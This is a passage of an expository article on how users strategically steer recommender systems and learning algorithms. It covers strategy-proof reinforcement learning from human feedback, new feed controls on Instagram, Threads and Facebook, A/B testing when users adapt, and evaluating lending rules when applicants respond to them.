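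The robust rule doesn't stop people from faking either. It is designed on the assumption that they will, and they still bear the burden of doing so. The 2020 version notes that a platform can include that burden in its own objective, but that a company interested only in accurate predictions may not do so. It also notes that faking can improve predictions if the people who find it easy are the ones the rule is meant to identify.

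### Strategy-proof learning from ratings

Many AI systems, including chatbots and some recommenders, learn from people who compare two outputs and say which is better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system estimates what each rater values and looks for the behaviour that suits the raters best overall. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

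In one of their examples, two raters judge two answers. One rater values only humour and the other only detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on humour and zero on detail. If both rate honestly, A gives them a total value of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the system chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes humour, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The system then chooses B, and the value she gets rises from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one dishonest rater among many can make the result almost worthless to everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

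No method can fully remove raters' incentive to game the algorithm without giving much worse results in some cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a method makes honesty every rater's best strategy, then with $k$ raters it can in some cases achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit to the raters. With ten raters, that is 10 percent. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can give terrible results, the first when all the other raters disagree with the one it follows and the second when nobody likes either option.

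This is a worst case, and the researchers avoid it by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its output independently of the others. For each feature, they use the median of the raters' estimated values instead of the average. Suppose three raters place values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on humour. If the third claims a value of 10, the average rises from 0.53 to 3.57, but the median stays at 0.5. She can move the median only by claiming less than 0.5, which would lower it when she wants it higher.

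The system estimates these values from a limited number of comparisons, and estimation errors leave some room for gaming. To allow for these errors, the method chooses the output that does best under the least favourable estimates. A rater's possible gain from gaming then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons have to cover everything the system might do, not just its best options, because a lie could push it towards any option.

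The method loses accuracy. When all the raters agree, the guaranteed limit on the error is $k$ times larger than it would be for a single rater, and ten raters would each need 100 times as many comparisons to make up for it. A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If two raters don't care about a feature and the third values it at 0.9, the median is zero. The result provably approaches the best possible as raters and comparisons increase, but only if the median approaches the average, which it won't if a small group has strong tastes that most people don't share. The minority that gains from steering in the other models would therefore get little from this one. The paper's support for the method is theoretical.

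### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the platform needs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a prior | Knowledge of tastes from data that users don't steer | Feeds of new users |
| Ignoring some views | Items that reveal little, and users who believe the promise | Any personal feed |
| Choosing the opening items | Items that people like and that also separate the groups | Feeds of new users |
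| Delay | Users who discount heavily and know about the delay | Short relationships |
| Differential privacy | Many users per model, and a limit on everything each person contributes | Models shared by many users |
| Allowing for the cost of faking | Measured costs, and correct answers for a sample of people | Scores for credit, benefits or access |
| Median of ratings | Many raters, each with many comparisons | Models trained on explicit ratings |

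Only the method that accounts for how hard it is to fake has been tested in a field experiment with real payments. It is also the only one in the table that leaves people a clear reason to fake, so a platform would not choose it to get sincere data.

Remedies that deter gaming can still leave users below the minimum payoff that Cen and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness requires. A long enough delay, for example, would stop the cat viewer from steering her recommendations but leave her with the lower payoff of a naive user. Differential privacy would keep her recommendations close to what the platform shows people in general. The prior does better in Haupt and colleagues' example because it raises a naive user's payoff, which is possible only because the platform already knows what people like.

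## Letting users say directly what they want

Much of the steering described so far is users' only way to tell the platform what they want. The viewer who skips a cat clip she would enjoy does so because she wants fewer cat clips. Cen and colleagues propose two ways to let her say so directly. A platform can offer several algorithms and let her switch between them whenever she likes, or it can make feedback easy to give and then act on it.

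### Giving the naive user more

Strategy-proof systems often make it harder for users to depart from naive behaviour. Cen and colleagues would instead make gaming less rewarding by giving naive users nearly everything they could get from it.

A large enough effort penalty would stop the film user who likes five A films and one B film from gaming the algorithm, but it would leave her with her naive payoff of 0.30. If she could instead name the six films she likes, and the platform filled its personalised slots with them, her payoff would be 0.05 × 6/20 + 0.95 × 1, or about 0.97, and she could not raise it by faking her preferences.

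Feedback mainly helps when the platform's user models are misspecified. A user who keeps objecting to her feed shows the platform that none of its models fits her, and her objections suggest what a better one would contain. Using them to build a new model is safer than adding whichever model best fits her clicks, because they describe the feed itself. A model can fit clicks well and still ruin the feed, as the "likes half" model did for the film user.

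Letting users choose among algorithms helps with the other two causes of gaming, a changing mood and an algorithm that works against the user. A user can pick an algorithm to suit her mood, which Cen and colleagues think is more reliable than having the platform guess it, and she can ignore one that serves her badly. The user who wants A films on some visits and B films on others gets 0.50 from one feed. With two feeds she gets 0.98, the same as with two accounts, as long as each feed learns only from what she does in it. If the platform pools her clicks, both feeds will be chosen as if she likes everything.

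Offering a choice of algorithms guarantees the user at least as high a payoff as a single algorithm would, and Cen and colleagues argue that it therefore improves trustworthiness. But an extra algorithm can break the no-gain condition. Suppose a video service offers only a chronological feed, and 60 percent of it is cat clips. The cat viewer gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, and since the feed doesn't learn, she has nothing to gain by pretending. The service then adds the personalised feed from the earlier example. Behaving naively there would give her only 0.60, but by watching just under 64 percent of the cat clips she can get 0.73, so she now has a reason to game the service if the effort is small.

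The alternatives also have to be good, or users will return to the feed they distrust, as the people who switched off personalisation on Xiaohongshu did.

### The controls that companies have launched

Several platforms already offer more than one feed. Meta's *User Control*, a list the company updated in March 2026, includes a reverse-chronological feed, a feed of favourite accounts, a Friends tab and, on the text-based network Threads, custom feeds for chosen topics or people. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user, as Trattner (2026) explains in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*

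Controls that let users directly request what they want to see are newer. Instagram tested one called Your Algorithm on Reels, its short videos, in October 2025 and launched it in December. It extended the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. According to Social Media Today, Instagram lists topics based on a user's activity, and the user can then edit the list.

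Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained why the app lets users correct what it infers about them in a post that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. People used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow. Following lost most of its effect once recommended posts from strangers took over the main feed, and users had no other way to tell the system what they wanted. Ranking systems store posts as coordinates, with similar posts close together, and nobody could read those numbers. Large language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, so Instagram can show users its inferences in a form they can correct.

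Meta announced Dear Algo for Threads in February 2026, in *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*. A user writes a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what she wants more or less of, and Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds. The idea came from users, who were already writing "dear threads algo" posts, as Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged in a remark quoted in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*.

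In October 2026, Facebook began letting people type requests in ordinary words for the main feed and Reels. When people mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about it (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). Meta promises that recommendations will adapt "within the same session" (quoted in Sunil, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, 2026). TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters, but Trattner notes that, according to TikTok, the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

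### When a request and later clicks disagree

All these controls are added to a recommender that still learns from behaviour. According to Trattner, Meta says that Facebook combines written requests with its existing signals. When Dear Algo came out, PPC Land pointed out that Meta had not disclosed how it weighs a request against other signals or what it does with conflicting requests.

Facebook's older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the ranking score of a reel and others like it, according to a Meta statement quoted by Social Media Today. Platforms also predict what people would say if asked. Instagram estimates how likely a person is to click "Interested" on a post, using signals such as what she has reshared before, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. This prediction therefore depends partly on behaviour that she may have adjusted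 to steer her feed.

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code that shows such weights. One analyst who follows the releases reports that a predicted "not interested" counted for −55.72 points in December 2026, compared with −43.2 in August, while a predicted like counted for 0.708 (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, so a 1 percent chance that a user will mark a post "not interested" cancels a 79 percent chance that she will like it. The published code may not match exactly what X runs, but with weights like these, a user could change her feed far more by insincerely marking a few posts "not interested" than by withholding likes.

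The cat example shows why it matters how the platform combines the two. Suppose the viewer asks for fewer cat clips, and the platform treats the request as strong evidence that she is an occasional viewer, giving that model a weight of 0.99. She then watches every cat clip she sees, because she enjoys them. Each one triples the odds that she is a fan, so after five clips "fan" is the more likely model again. Her request has no lasting effect unless she goes back to skipping clips. The platform could instead treat the request as an instruction and hold cat clips at 40 percent of her feed whatever she watches.

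| | Her payoff | Share of clips she watches |
|---|---|---|
| No control, naive behaviour | 0.60 | 100% |
| No control, steering | 0.73 | 86% |
| Request counts as evidence, and she protects it by skipping | 0.73 | 86% |
| Request fixes the share of cat clips | 0.80 | 100% |

Only the instruction restores naive behaviour, because it lets the user say separately that she enjoys each cat clip and that she wants fewer of them. Before, she had to express both by watching or skipping. A service paid by the view also gains, since she stops skipping clips she enjoys. But a service that earns more from cat clips than from other videos might still lose money by showing her fewer of them.

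Dear Algo partly follows the evidence approach. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, told users that a request expires after three days but that engaging with lots of the requested posts "should teach the main algo" to keep showing them. This gives someone who wants basketball posts only during one important game a new reason to avoid clicking on too many of them. Someone who always wants basketball posts must either repeat the request about 120 times a year or click on enough of them to teach the main algorithm.

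Trattner wants platforms to give every request a clear scope and duration. Showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests. A pause should last for its stated time even if the user reads a related article. "Show less" preferences could stay adaptive, as long as users know it. Meta already has one control with a fixed duration, a 30-day "snooze" for suggested posts. In 2025 the European Commission recommended that platforms give minors feedback tools with lasting effects, but its guidance is voluntary.

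Lasting exclusions limit what a platform can learn from its data. If users who exclude cat clips never see one, the platform can't tell from its log whether their tastes have changed, or use the log to predict how an algorithm that showed them some would perform. Asking users now and then whether they still want the exclusion is better than letting a few excluded posts through, which would provide the missing data but break the platform's promise to hide such posts.

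### How far ahead a user has to look

A platform can interpret a request correctly and still have an incentive not to follow it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* models this case. In the earlier example, a listener wants calm music at work, but a service that maximises listening time offers her favourite singer unless she turns him down more than 60 percent of the time.

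How much foresight she needs depends on what each kind of music is worth to her. Suppose calm music is worth $r_b=1$ each time she accepts it and the singer is worth $r_a=0.8$. Most listeners prefer the singer, so the service offers him first. If she always accepts, she gets 0.8 per offer. If she refuses the first offer, she gets nothing from it, but the service learns that she prefers calm music and plays that afterwards.

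Let $\gamma$ be the value she places on an offer relative to the one before it. Accepting is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma)$ in total and refusing is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so she refuses only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* expresses this as a minimum horizon, which is roughly the number of offers she has to take into account:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;>\;\frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

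In this example, the listener has to look five offers ahead. Over 100 offers, she gets a total value of 99 if she does and 80 if she doesn't. If the singer were worth 0.95 to her, she would have to look 20 offers ahead. So she has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the best one, which is also when she loses least by accepting it. If enough listeners shared her preference, the service would offer calm music first and she wouldn't need to look ahead.

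Now the service adds a small button that signals disinterest, and pressing it costs her an effort worth $c=0.02$. She can press it when the singer comes on and still listen to him just under 40 percent of the time. The first offer then brings her 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.30 instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls to

$$\frac{r_b-(0.4\,r_a-c)}{r_b-r_a}=\frac{1-0.30}{0.2}=3.5$$

The button helps more when it takes less effort to use, and it would be useless if that effort were 0.32. This supports Cen and colleagues' condition that feedback should take little effort.

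It also shows a limit of the button. If she pressed it and then listened to the singer every time, the service would keep offering him, because he would bring it 30 minutes of listening against 12 for calm music. She can use the button to tell the service who she is, but it has a reason to change what it plays only if she is willing to refuse the singer. When a platform's aims differ from the user's, feedback makes steering easier, but users still have to steer. The refusals in the log therefore still understate how much she enjoys the singer.

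The model is purely theoretical. It assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how every type of user behaves. It leaves out content creators. It also assumes that the platform maximises engagement, but a platform willing to change that objective could reduce the burden directly.

### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Public evidence on the newest controls is mostly anecdotal. For Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter tried Instagram's Your Algorithm control and found that the feed adjusted quickly. After the reporter added "snowboarding" as a topic, the first Reel carried that label, although it showed freestyle skiing. When the reporter asked for fewer ads, an error message appeared. One person's trial can show that a control has some effect, but not how much it changes the average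 feed or how long the change lasts.

Hayes said that Threads rejects requests for content it doesn't allow or recommend, and requests about subjects on which it doesn't yet have enough posts. The second rule affects people with rare tastes, who have the most to gain from saying what they want because a recommender is least likely to work it out from their behaviour.

Opinions differ on how many people will use these controls. A writer for Social Media Today expected few to use Instagram's, reasoning that most want to open the app and start scrolling, but gave no data. Instagram seems to think the control is too hard to find, since in June 2026 it was testing easier ways to reach it, including a panel that users pull down from the home screen. Mosseri conceded that some of these ideas "might not work", as Hutchinson reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (2026).

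The surveys and the music-player experiment described earlier suggest that many people do use simple buttons, especially when they believe that the buttons count.

If few people use a control for stating their preferences, it can't make the behavioral data much more reliable. Suppose half of all users steer the algorithm through their behavior and one in ten uses the control. At most a fifth of those who steer would stop because of it. Logs from the rest would be as unreliable as before, and the platform might trust them more.

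### Requests as something new to game

Cen and colleagues hope that good feedback will produce behaviour that looks approximately exogenous. But a request is also a response to the platform, and users can make requests strategically, just as they can click strategically.

Suppose a viewer wants cat clips to make up 30 percent of her feed, while her viewing record suggests 80 percent. The platform shows her the average of the two. If she asks for 30 percent, she gets 55. If she asks for none, she gets 40, which is closer to what she wants. So she asks for none, and the platform records that she dislikes cats. Any rule that discounts what users say in this way rewards them for exaggerating. If the platform gave her the share she asked for, she would have no reason to ask for anything but 30, or to change what she clicks on to influence her feed.

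Other people may also have a stake in what users ask for. In *Forget 'Subscribe'* (July 2026), Houghton urged music marketers to teach fans to use the new controls on Instagram, Threads and TikTok to boost an artist's reach. A fan who asks for more of a band she loves is using the control as intended, even if a marketer gave her the idea. A fan who asks for it only to help the band, and then plays clips she doesn't care about, resembles the majority users who rated a niche item they had no interest in.

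Dear Algo makes such campaigns easy, because a repost copies the request. PPC Land suggested that popular requests could shift what whole groups of users see at the same time. Each repost changes only the feed of the person who makes it, but if the platform counts the resulting views as evidence of general popularity, a few thousand loyal fans could push a song into the feeds of people who never asked for it. The platform can reduce this risk by ignoring views of requested posts when it decides what to recommend to everyone else.

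Public requests may also be less honest than private ones. People who hide embarrassing interests from a recommender are unlikely to announce them to their followers, and some may ask for subjects that seem worthier than the ones they want to read about. Letting users make requests privately avoids this problem.

Platforms can also treat what users say as a request when they didn't mean it as one. Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and ads they see, a change it announced about two months earlier (Meta, 2025). Somebody who asks a chatbot about a friend's illness isn't asking for videos about it. If she learns that the conversation will shape her feed, she may stop asking such questions or ask them somewhere else.

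### Measuring whether people stop steering

No published study appears to have measured strategization before and after a platform introduced one of these controls. The launches are poor natural experiments. Dear Algo started in four English-speaking countries, which differ from other countries in many ways, and the people there who use it are probably those who already steered their feeds most.

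A platform could test whether letting users say directly what they want reduces gaming by randomly assigning accounts to three versions of the service. The first offers no way to make direct requests. The second treats requests as evidence alongside clicks. The third honors each request for a stated period, whatever the user does next. Each group should read an accurate description of its own version, because people who don't know that a request will hold have no reason to stop avoiding clicks that might undo it.

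Within each version, the platform would run the strategization test described earlier and estimate $E_1-E_0$, which should be positive when users steer. Let $S_0$ be this difference in the version without a user control, $S_1$ in the version where requests count as evidence, and $S_2$ in the version where requests are binding. If Cen and colleagues are right, $S_1$ and $S_2$ should both be lower than $S_0$. If the argument about conflicting signals is also right, only $S_2$ should be close to zero.

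The trial has to be large because detecting a gap between $S_0$ and $S_2$ takes four times as many users as detecting an $E_1-E_0$ of the same size in a single group. A few weeks of data from before the control appears would help, because the platform could compare each account with its own past. The comparison should include everyone who had access to a control, not just those who opened it.

The platform should also ask a random sample of users how much of each topic they want and whether they enjoyed particular posts, and promise to keep the answers from the recommender. Comparing the amounts they say they want with their requests would reveal exaggeration. Their answers about particular posts would show whether they still skip things they enjoy. In the cat example, the viewer who has no control skips about 36 percent of the cat clips she would enjoy, but she should skip none of them once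 her request is binding.

The same trial should include Trattner's tests, because a user control that doesn't work can't change anyone's incentives. These tests check whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. On Threads, reposted requests could spread between trial groups, so the platform should assign each cluster of connected accounts to a single group or switch off reposting for the trial. The trial should run for several months, because users may keep their old habits until they see that their clicks don't override a request.

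## Evaluating a new algorithm while some users still strategize

Some users will probably keep strategizing after any remedy, because they never find the new controls, don't trust them, or act out of habit. A platform's forecasts improve as fewer users strategize, but the few who still do can lead it to the wrong decision. In the 20-film example, plain reweighting made a good filter look harmful once about 4 percent of users were strategic. The platform can instead try the new algorithm on real users, or model how people adapt and correct its logs accordingly.

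### What a live test can show

In an A/B test, a platform randomly assigns users to a control group, which keeps the current algorithm, or a test group, which gets the new one. Because the test group responds to the new algorithm, the test captures any change in behaviour that happens while it runs, which a forecast from old logs can't do.

But users take time to adapt. Suppose everyone in the test of the filter is like the strategic film user, and the platform learns afresh for the test group. Each day, one in 20 of those who still use the old strategy switch to the new one. The platform gets 0.27 clicks per recommendation from users who haven't switched and 0.95 from those who have, compared with 0.78 in the control group. The test group averages 0.45 over the first two weeks, so the platform would drop the filter. The test group's daily figure passes the control group's on day 29, but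 its average since the start doesn't until day 79. A platform that looks only at the latest days would therefore find out much sooner that the filter increases clicks.

Such reversals seem uncommon in practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom thought short and long tests usually point in the same direction. In a Netflix review of 200 tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

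But the exceptions tend to be changes to content quality signals, aggressive monetisation and pricing. A toxicity filter is a change of the first kind. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but above the control group's after three months. Facebook switched off some quality rules for a random group of users, who saw about 0.4 percent more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. People may just be tiring of bad content, so these cases aren't evidence of strategization. But they show that a short test can mislead about this kind of change, and most tests in the industry last two weeks or less.

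### Beliefs about the whole platform

A longer test doesn't help if users never realise that anything has changed. People's ideas about an app come from years of use, friends and the news, and concern the app as a whole. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, so a user has little chance of working out which version she has.

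Auctions are the clearest case. Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov point out in *A/B Testing of Auctions* (2016) that bidders submit their bids before the platform splits them into groups, so each bid responds to the mixture of the two designs. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) reports a related bias in advertising markets, where bidders behave differently depending on whether every auction uses the old design, every auction uses the new one, or the two run side by side.

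A test can miss the benefit of a new feed algorithm if users don't know the algorithm has changed. Suppose the video service tests a version that keeps cat clips at 40 percent of the cat viewer's feed whatever she watches, but doesn't tell her. Under the current algorithm, she already keeps them at 40 percent by skipping just over a third of them, and she watches 86 percent of all the clips she sees. In the test group, she gets the same feed and has no reason to behave differently, so the test finds no effect. If the service launched the new version and explained it, she would watch every clip, and her views would rise by about a sixth.

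Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give this kind of error a formula. Let $\tau^*$ be the effect of moving everyone from the old algorithm to the new one, and $\tau_{\exp}(\rho)$ the effect that a test finds when a share $\rho$ of users has the new one. Then

$$\text{Bias}(\rho)=\tau_{\exp}(\rho)-\tau^*$$

For the cat viewer, the bias in the share of clips watched is −14 percentage points. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the gaming platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch but had a positive effect after both. They suspect that creators redesigned their thumbnails and that the algorithm learned from the extra engagement. Users' beliefs, which they don't discuss, would add to the same error. Their evidence is only suggestive, because other things can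 change between a test and a launch.

### Duration, disclosure and repeated measurement

A platform can test ordinary ranking changes for two weeks and reserve tests of several months for changes that alter what users gain by steering, such as a quality filter, a new signal or a cap on a topic. Workshop participants thought that even a few long experiments were worth running, because they show how well the short ones predict. On social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of the final effect and a three-month test about seven eighths.

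Short tests also over-represent very active users. In the music-player experiment, frequent listeners responded more strongly to the promise of recommendations than infrequent listeners did, so a short test may include an unusually large share of people who steer.

To measure the effect of disclosure, the platform could give the new algorithm to two test groups and send only one of them an accurate notice about it. The control group should get an accurate notice of similar length about the current algorithm. The difference between the two test groups estimates how much of the new algorithm's effect depends on what users believe, although part of it may come from receiving any notice at all. If the platform plans to announce the change at launch, it should give more weight to the results from the group that got the notice. Zheng and Zhao also recommend a stage in which half of all users have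 the new algorithm. If the effect grows with the share of users who have the new algorithm, that suggests the small test understated it.

Repeated measurement can separate an algorithm's immediate effect from the effect of users' adaptation to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses difference-in-differences to estimate how users' responses change during Microsoft's experiments. In the simplest form of this method, the platform subtracts the early gap between the two groups from the late gap. In the filter test, the gap is −0.51 clicks on the first day and +0.01 on day 29, so adaptation has added 0.52 clicks.

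A platform can also isolate the immediate effect by randomising page views instead of people. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* did this to forecast a change to an advertising system "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". The researchers assigned each page view separately, so nobody stayed in one group long enough to adapt to it. Their forecasts closely matched the results of a live trial that lowered the bar for prominent advertisements by about 18 percent. A platform that runs both kinds of test can compare the results to see how much people adapt.

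The recommender also adapts, as in the sleep-reminder campaign that Luo studied, and this complicates all of these comparisons. To find out what users have learned, a platform can end a test by switching both groups to the existing algorithm and restoring their profiles from before the test. Any difference that appears immediately afterwards must come from the users.

### Correcting a log of loan applications

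Some rules are too risky to test on people. A bank that tries out a bad lending rule can do lasting harm to the applicants it assigns to that rule. Vo and colleagues show how to judge a new rule from old records when applicants change in response to the rule. Their setting is a single decision, as in strategic classification, and it runs as follows:

1. An applicant arrives with features $x_0$, such as bands for credit score, income and debt. The bank approves her with probability $\pi(x_0)$.
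2. If the bank refuses her, it sends her at least two personal recommendations. Each consists of a changed set of features and the chance of approval that would come with it.
3. She adopts one of the recommendations or stays as she is. Her final features are $x_1$.
4. If she has changed, the bank decides again, with probability $\pi(x_1)$. Otherwise the refusal stands.
5. The bank records the outcome $y$, for example its profit on the loan.

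In step 3 she picks the option with the highest value of $\pi(x)-\alpha\,d(x,x_0)$. The distance $d$ measures the time, money or effort a change takes. The bank knows $d$, which is the same for everyone. It doesn't know her cost sensitivity $\alpha$, which measures how much that burden matters to her.

The value of a rule is the average outcome it produces. If $t_0$ and $t_1$ are the first and final decisions, this value splits into four factors:

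$$V(\pi)=\sum_{x_0,t_0,x_1,t_1}\mathbb E[Y|x_1,t_1]\;P_\pi(t_1|x_1,t_0,x_0)\;P_\pi(x_1|t_0,x_0)\;P_\pi(t_0,x_0)$$

The bank can use past loans to estimate the first factor, the average outcome for given final features and a given decision. It can calculate the second and fourth, which describe its own decisions, from the new rule and a count of who applies. The third factor is harder to estimate because it describes how applicants would change under a rule that none of them has faced.

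To predict this, Vo and colleagues assume that cost sensitivity is log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve:

$$\ln\alpha\;|\;x_0\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(\beta^\top\phi(x_0)+\beta_0,\;\sigma^2\big)$$

The centre of the curve depends on the applicant's original features, which $\phi$ turns into numbers, and the spread $\sigma$ is the same for everyone. A log-normal curve is a natural choice if many separate influences, such as spare time and savings, multiply to make a change easier or harder.

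Each applicant's choice puts her cost sensitivity $\alpha$ within a range. Suppose her chance of approval is 0.2 now, 0.6 one score band higher and 0.8 two bands higher, at distances of 1 and 2. If she moves up only one band, the first step's gain of 0.4 was worth its cost and the second step's gain of 0.2 was not, so $\alpha$ is between 0.2 and 0.4. The bank chooses the values of $\beta$, $\beta_0$ and $\sigma$ that make all the recorded choices most probable.

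### A case with two score bands

Suppose there are only two bands. Moving up raises an applicant's chance from 0.2 to 0.6 under the old rule and from 0.2 to 0.9 under the new one. The median cost sensitivity is 0.3, the spread of its logarithm is 0.5, and the distance is 1.

An applicant moves up if $\alpha$ is smaller than what she gains, which is 0.4 under the old rule and 0.7 under the new one. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the shares who move are

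$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.4/0.3)}{0.5}\right)\approx 0.72\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{0.5}\right)\approx 0.95$$

Plain reweighting gives each logged loan to someone who moved up a weight of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, because the new rule approves such people 1.5 times as often. The reweighting leaves the number of people who move up unchanged.

| Per 1,000 refused applicants | Old rule | New rule, plain reweighting | New rule, corrected |
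|---|---|---|---|
| Move up a band | 717 | 717 | 955 |
| Then get a loan | 430 | 646 | 859 |

Plain reweighting evaluates a new lending rule using the people who changed their behavior in response to the old rule, but the new rule leads a third more people to do so. A bank that used this estimate to set aside money for 646 loans would have to fund 859.

The bank needs both the median and the spread to make the correction, and it can't work out both from one share. A median of 0.225 with a spread of 1 also predicts that 72 percent move under the old rule, but it predicts that 87 percent move under the new one and that the bank makes 785 loans. The bank therefore has to offer different gains to people who start with the same features. If it had also told some applicants about a change of the same size that was worth only 0.2, about 21 percent of them would have moved. Only a median of 0.3 with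 a spread of 0.5 fits both shares.

### The doubly robust estimator

Vo and colleagues combine a model of outcomes with reweighting:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\sum\hat\mu(x_1,t_1)\,\hat P_\pi(x_0,t_0,x_1,t_1)\;+\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_{1,i},t_{1,i})\big)$$

The first part applies $\hat\mu$, the bank's estimate of the average outcome, to the applicants expected under the new rule. The second part reweights the errors that $\hat\mu$ made on $m$ logged applicants. The weight $w_i$ is the probability of applicant $i$'s path, including her decision to change, under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one.

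Suppose each loan in the upper band earns the bank 1, but its model predicts 0.8. The first part is then 859.4 × 0.8 = 687.5. The second part uses the error of 0.2 on each of the 430 logged loans. Each error has a weight of about 2, which is 1.5 for the higher approval rate times 1.33 for the larger number of people who move. The second part adds 171.9, bringing the total to the correct 859.4.

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because, with enough data, it reaches the true value if either the outcome model is correct or every path that can occur under the new rule could also occur under the old one. But both parts of the estimator use the cost model. With the wrong median of 0.225 and spread of 1 in that model, the estimator returns 785 however good the outcome model is.

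### Simulated tests

Vo and colleagues first simulated applicants with two features, each a whole number from −10 to 10, and gave each refused applicant three recommendations. As they increased the number of applicants from 1,000 to 11,000 in steps of 500, with 30 runs at each size, the estimates of the cost model and of the rule's value both approached the true values. The estimator still worked when the old rule had made some paths very rare, which caused reweighting alone to fail. It also worked when the outcome model was wrong and using that model alone failed.

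The researchers then took 1,000 German credit records and used a generative model to make 200,000 more. Applicants could change eight of the 18 features, and each refused applicant received three recommendations, each altering one feature. The errors again shrank as the number of applicants grew from 9,500 to 190,000. When the researchers ran their estimator with a wrong cost model, it put the median cost sensitivity of an average applicant at about 1.2 instead of 1.6 and the spread at 0.7 instead of 1.0, and its forecasts stayed wrong. The paper plots the errors but doesn't give their size.

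In both experiments, a computer generated the applicants' reactions from the same behavioural model that the estimator assumes. The results therefore confirm the mathematics, but they can't show whether real applicants behave this way. The experiments also didn't include an estimator that ignores adaptation, so they don't show how much a bank would gain by switching.

In one test, Vo and colleagues violated the behavioural model by adding 1,000 applicants who turned down every recommendation and moved to random features instead. The bias shrank as the data grew, but only because the number of these applicants stayed fixed while the number of other applicants grew. On a real platform, their share would probably stay the same, and so would the bias.

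### Why the record from before the change matters

Suppose a lender publishes its whole rule, so people adapt before they apply and the lender sees only their final features. Among 2,000 people, half naturally belong in the lower band and half in the upper. If 717 move up, the log has 1,717 people in the upper band and 283 in the lower. The log would look the same if 1,717 people had always belonged in the upper band and nobody had moved, so collecting more of this data cannot distinguish the two cases. But the new rule would bring the upper band to 1,955 people in the first case and might change nothing in the second.

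In Vo and colleagues' scheme, the correction is possible because the lender records people's original features before telling them what would help.

A feed has no moment when the platform can observe users before they strategize, because people may steer it from the first day. The equivalent of a user's original features is how she would respond if her response had no effect on her feed. The platform could approximate this by asking users whether they enjoyed an item, as in the strategization test. It would also have to record what it told each user about the algorithm, when it told her, and how she behaved afterwards. Instagram's Your Algorithm control comes close, because Instagram can compare a user's topics before and after she edits them. But it infers the original topics from behaviour that she may already have adjusted.

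Even with these records, the problem is harder for a feed than for a lender, because the platform would have to estimate both each viewer's tastes and the effort it takes her to steer the feed. Cen and colleagues think this may work in simple settings but doubt it would on a large social network, where people differ greatly, act for reasons the platform can't see, and could be shown an enormous number of possible feeds.

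### Searching for a good rule

Vo and colleagues evaluate one proposed rule. Research on performative policy learning searches for the best rule when people respond to it. *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2024) considers an institution, such as a college, that repeatedly announces a rule, sees how a new group of applicants responds, and adjusts the rule. Applicants can change only a few features, such as language test scores. A neural network or similar model estimates how likely an applicant is to report each possible score, given her fixed features and the chance of admission that each score would bring.

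Chen and colleagues argue that a college doesn't need the original scores, which are hard to obtain. This is consistent with Vo and colleagues, because repeated announcements supply the missing information. If a lender offers a gain of 0.2 to one group of applicants and 0.4 to the next, and the groups are otherwise alike, it can learn how people respond by comparing the size of the upper band in the two groups. But the method requires several rounds of real decisions under rules that may be bad. It also relies on new people arriving each time, whereas a feed tests its algorithms on the same users, who remember the previous one.

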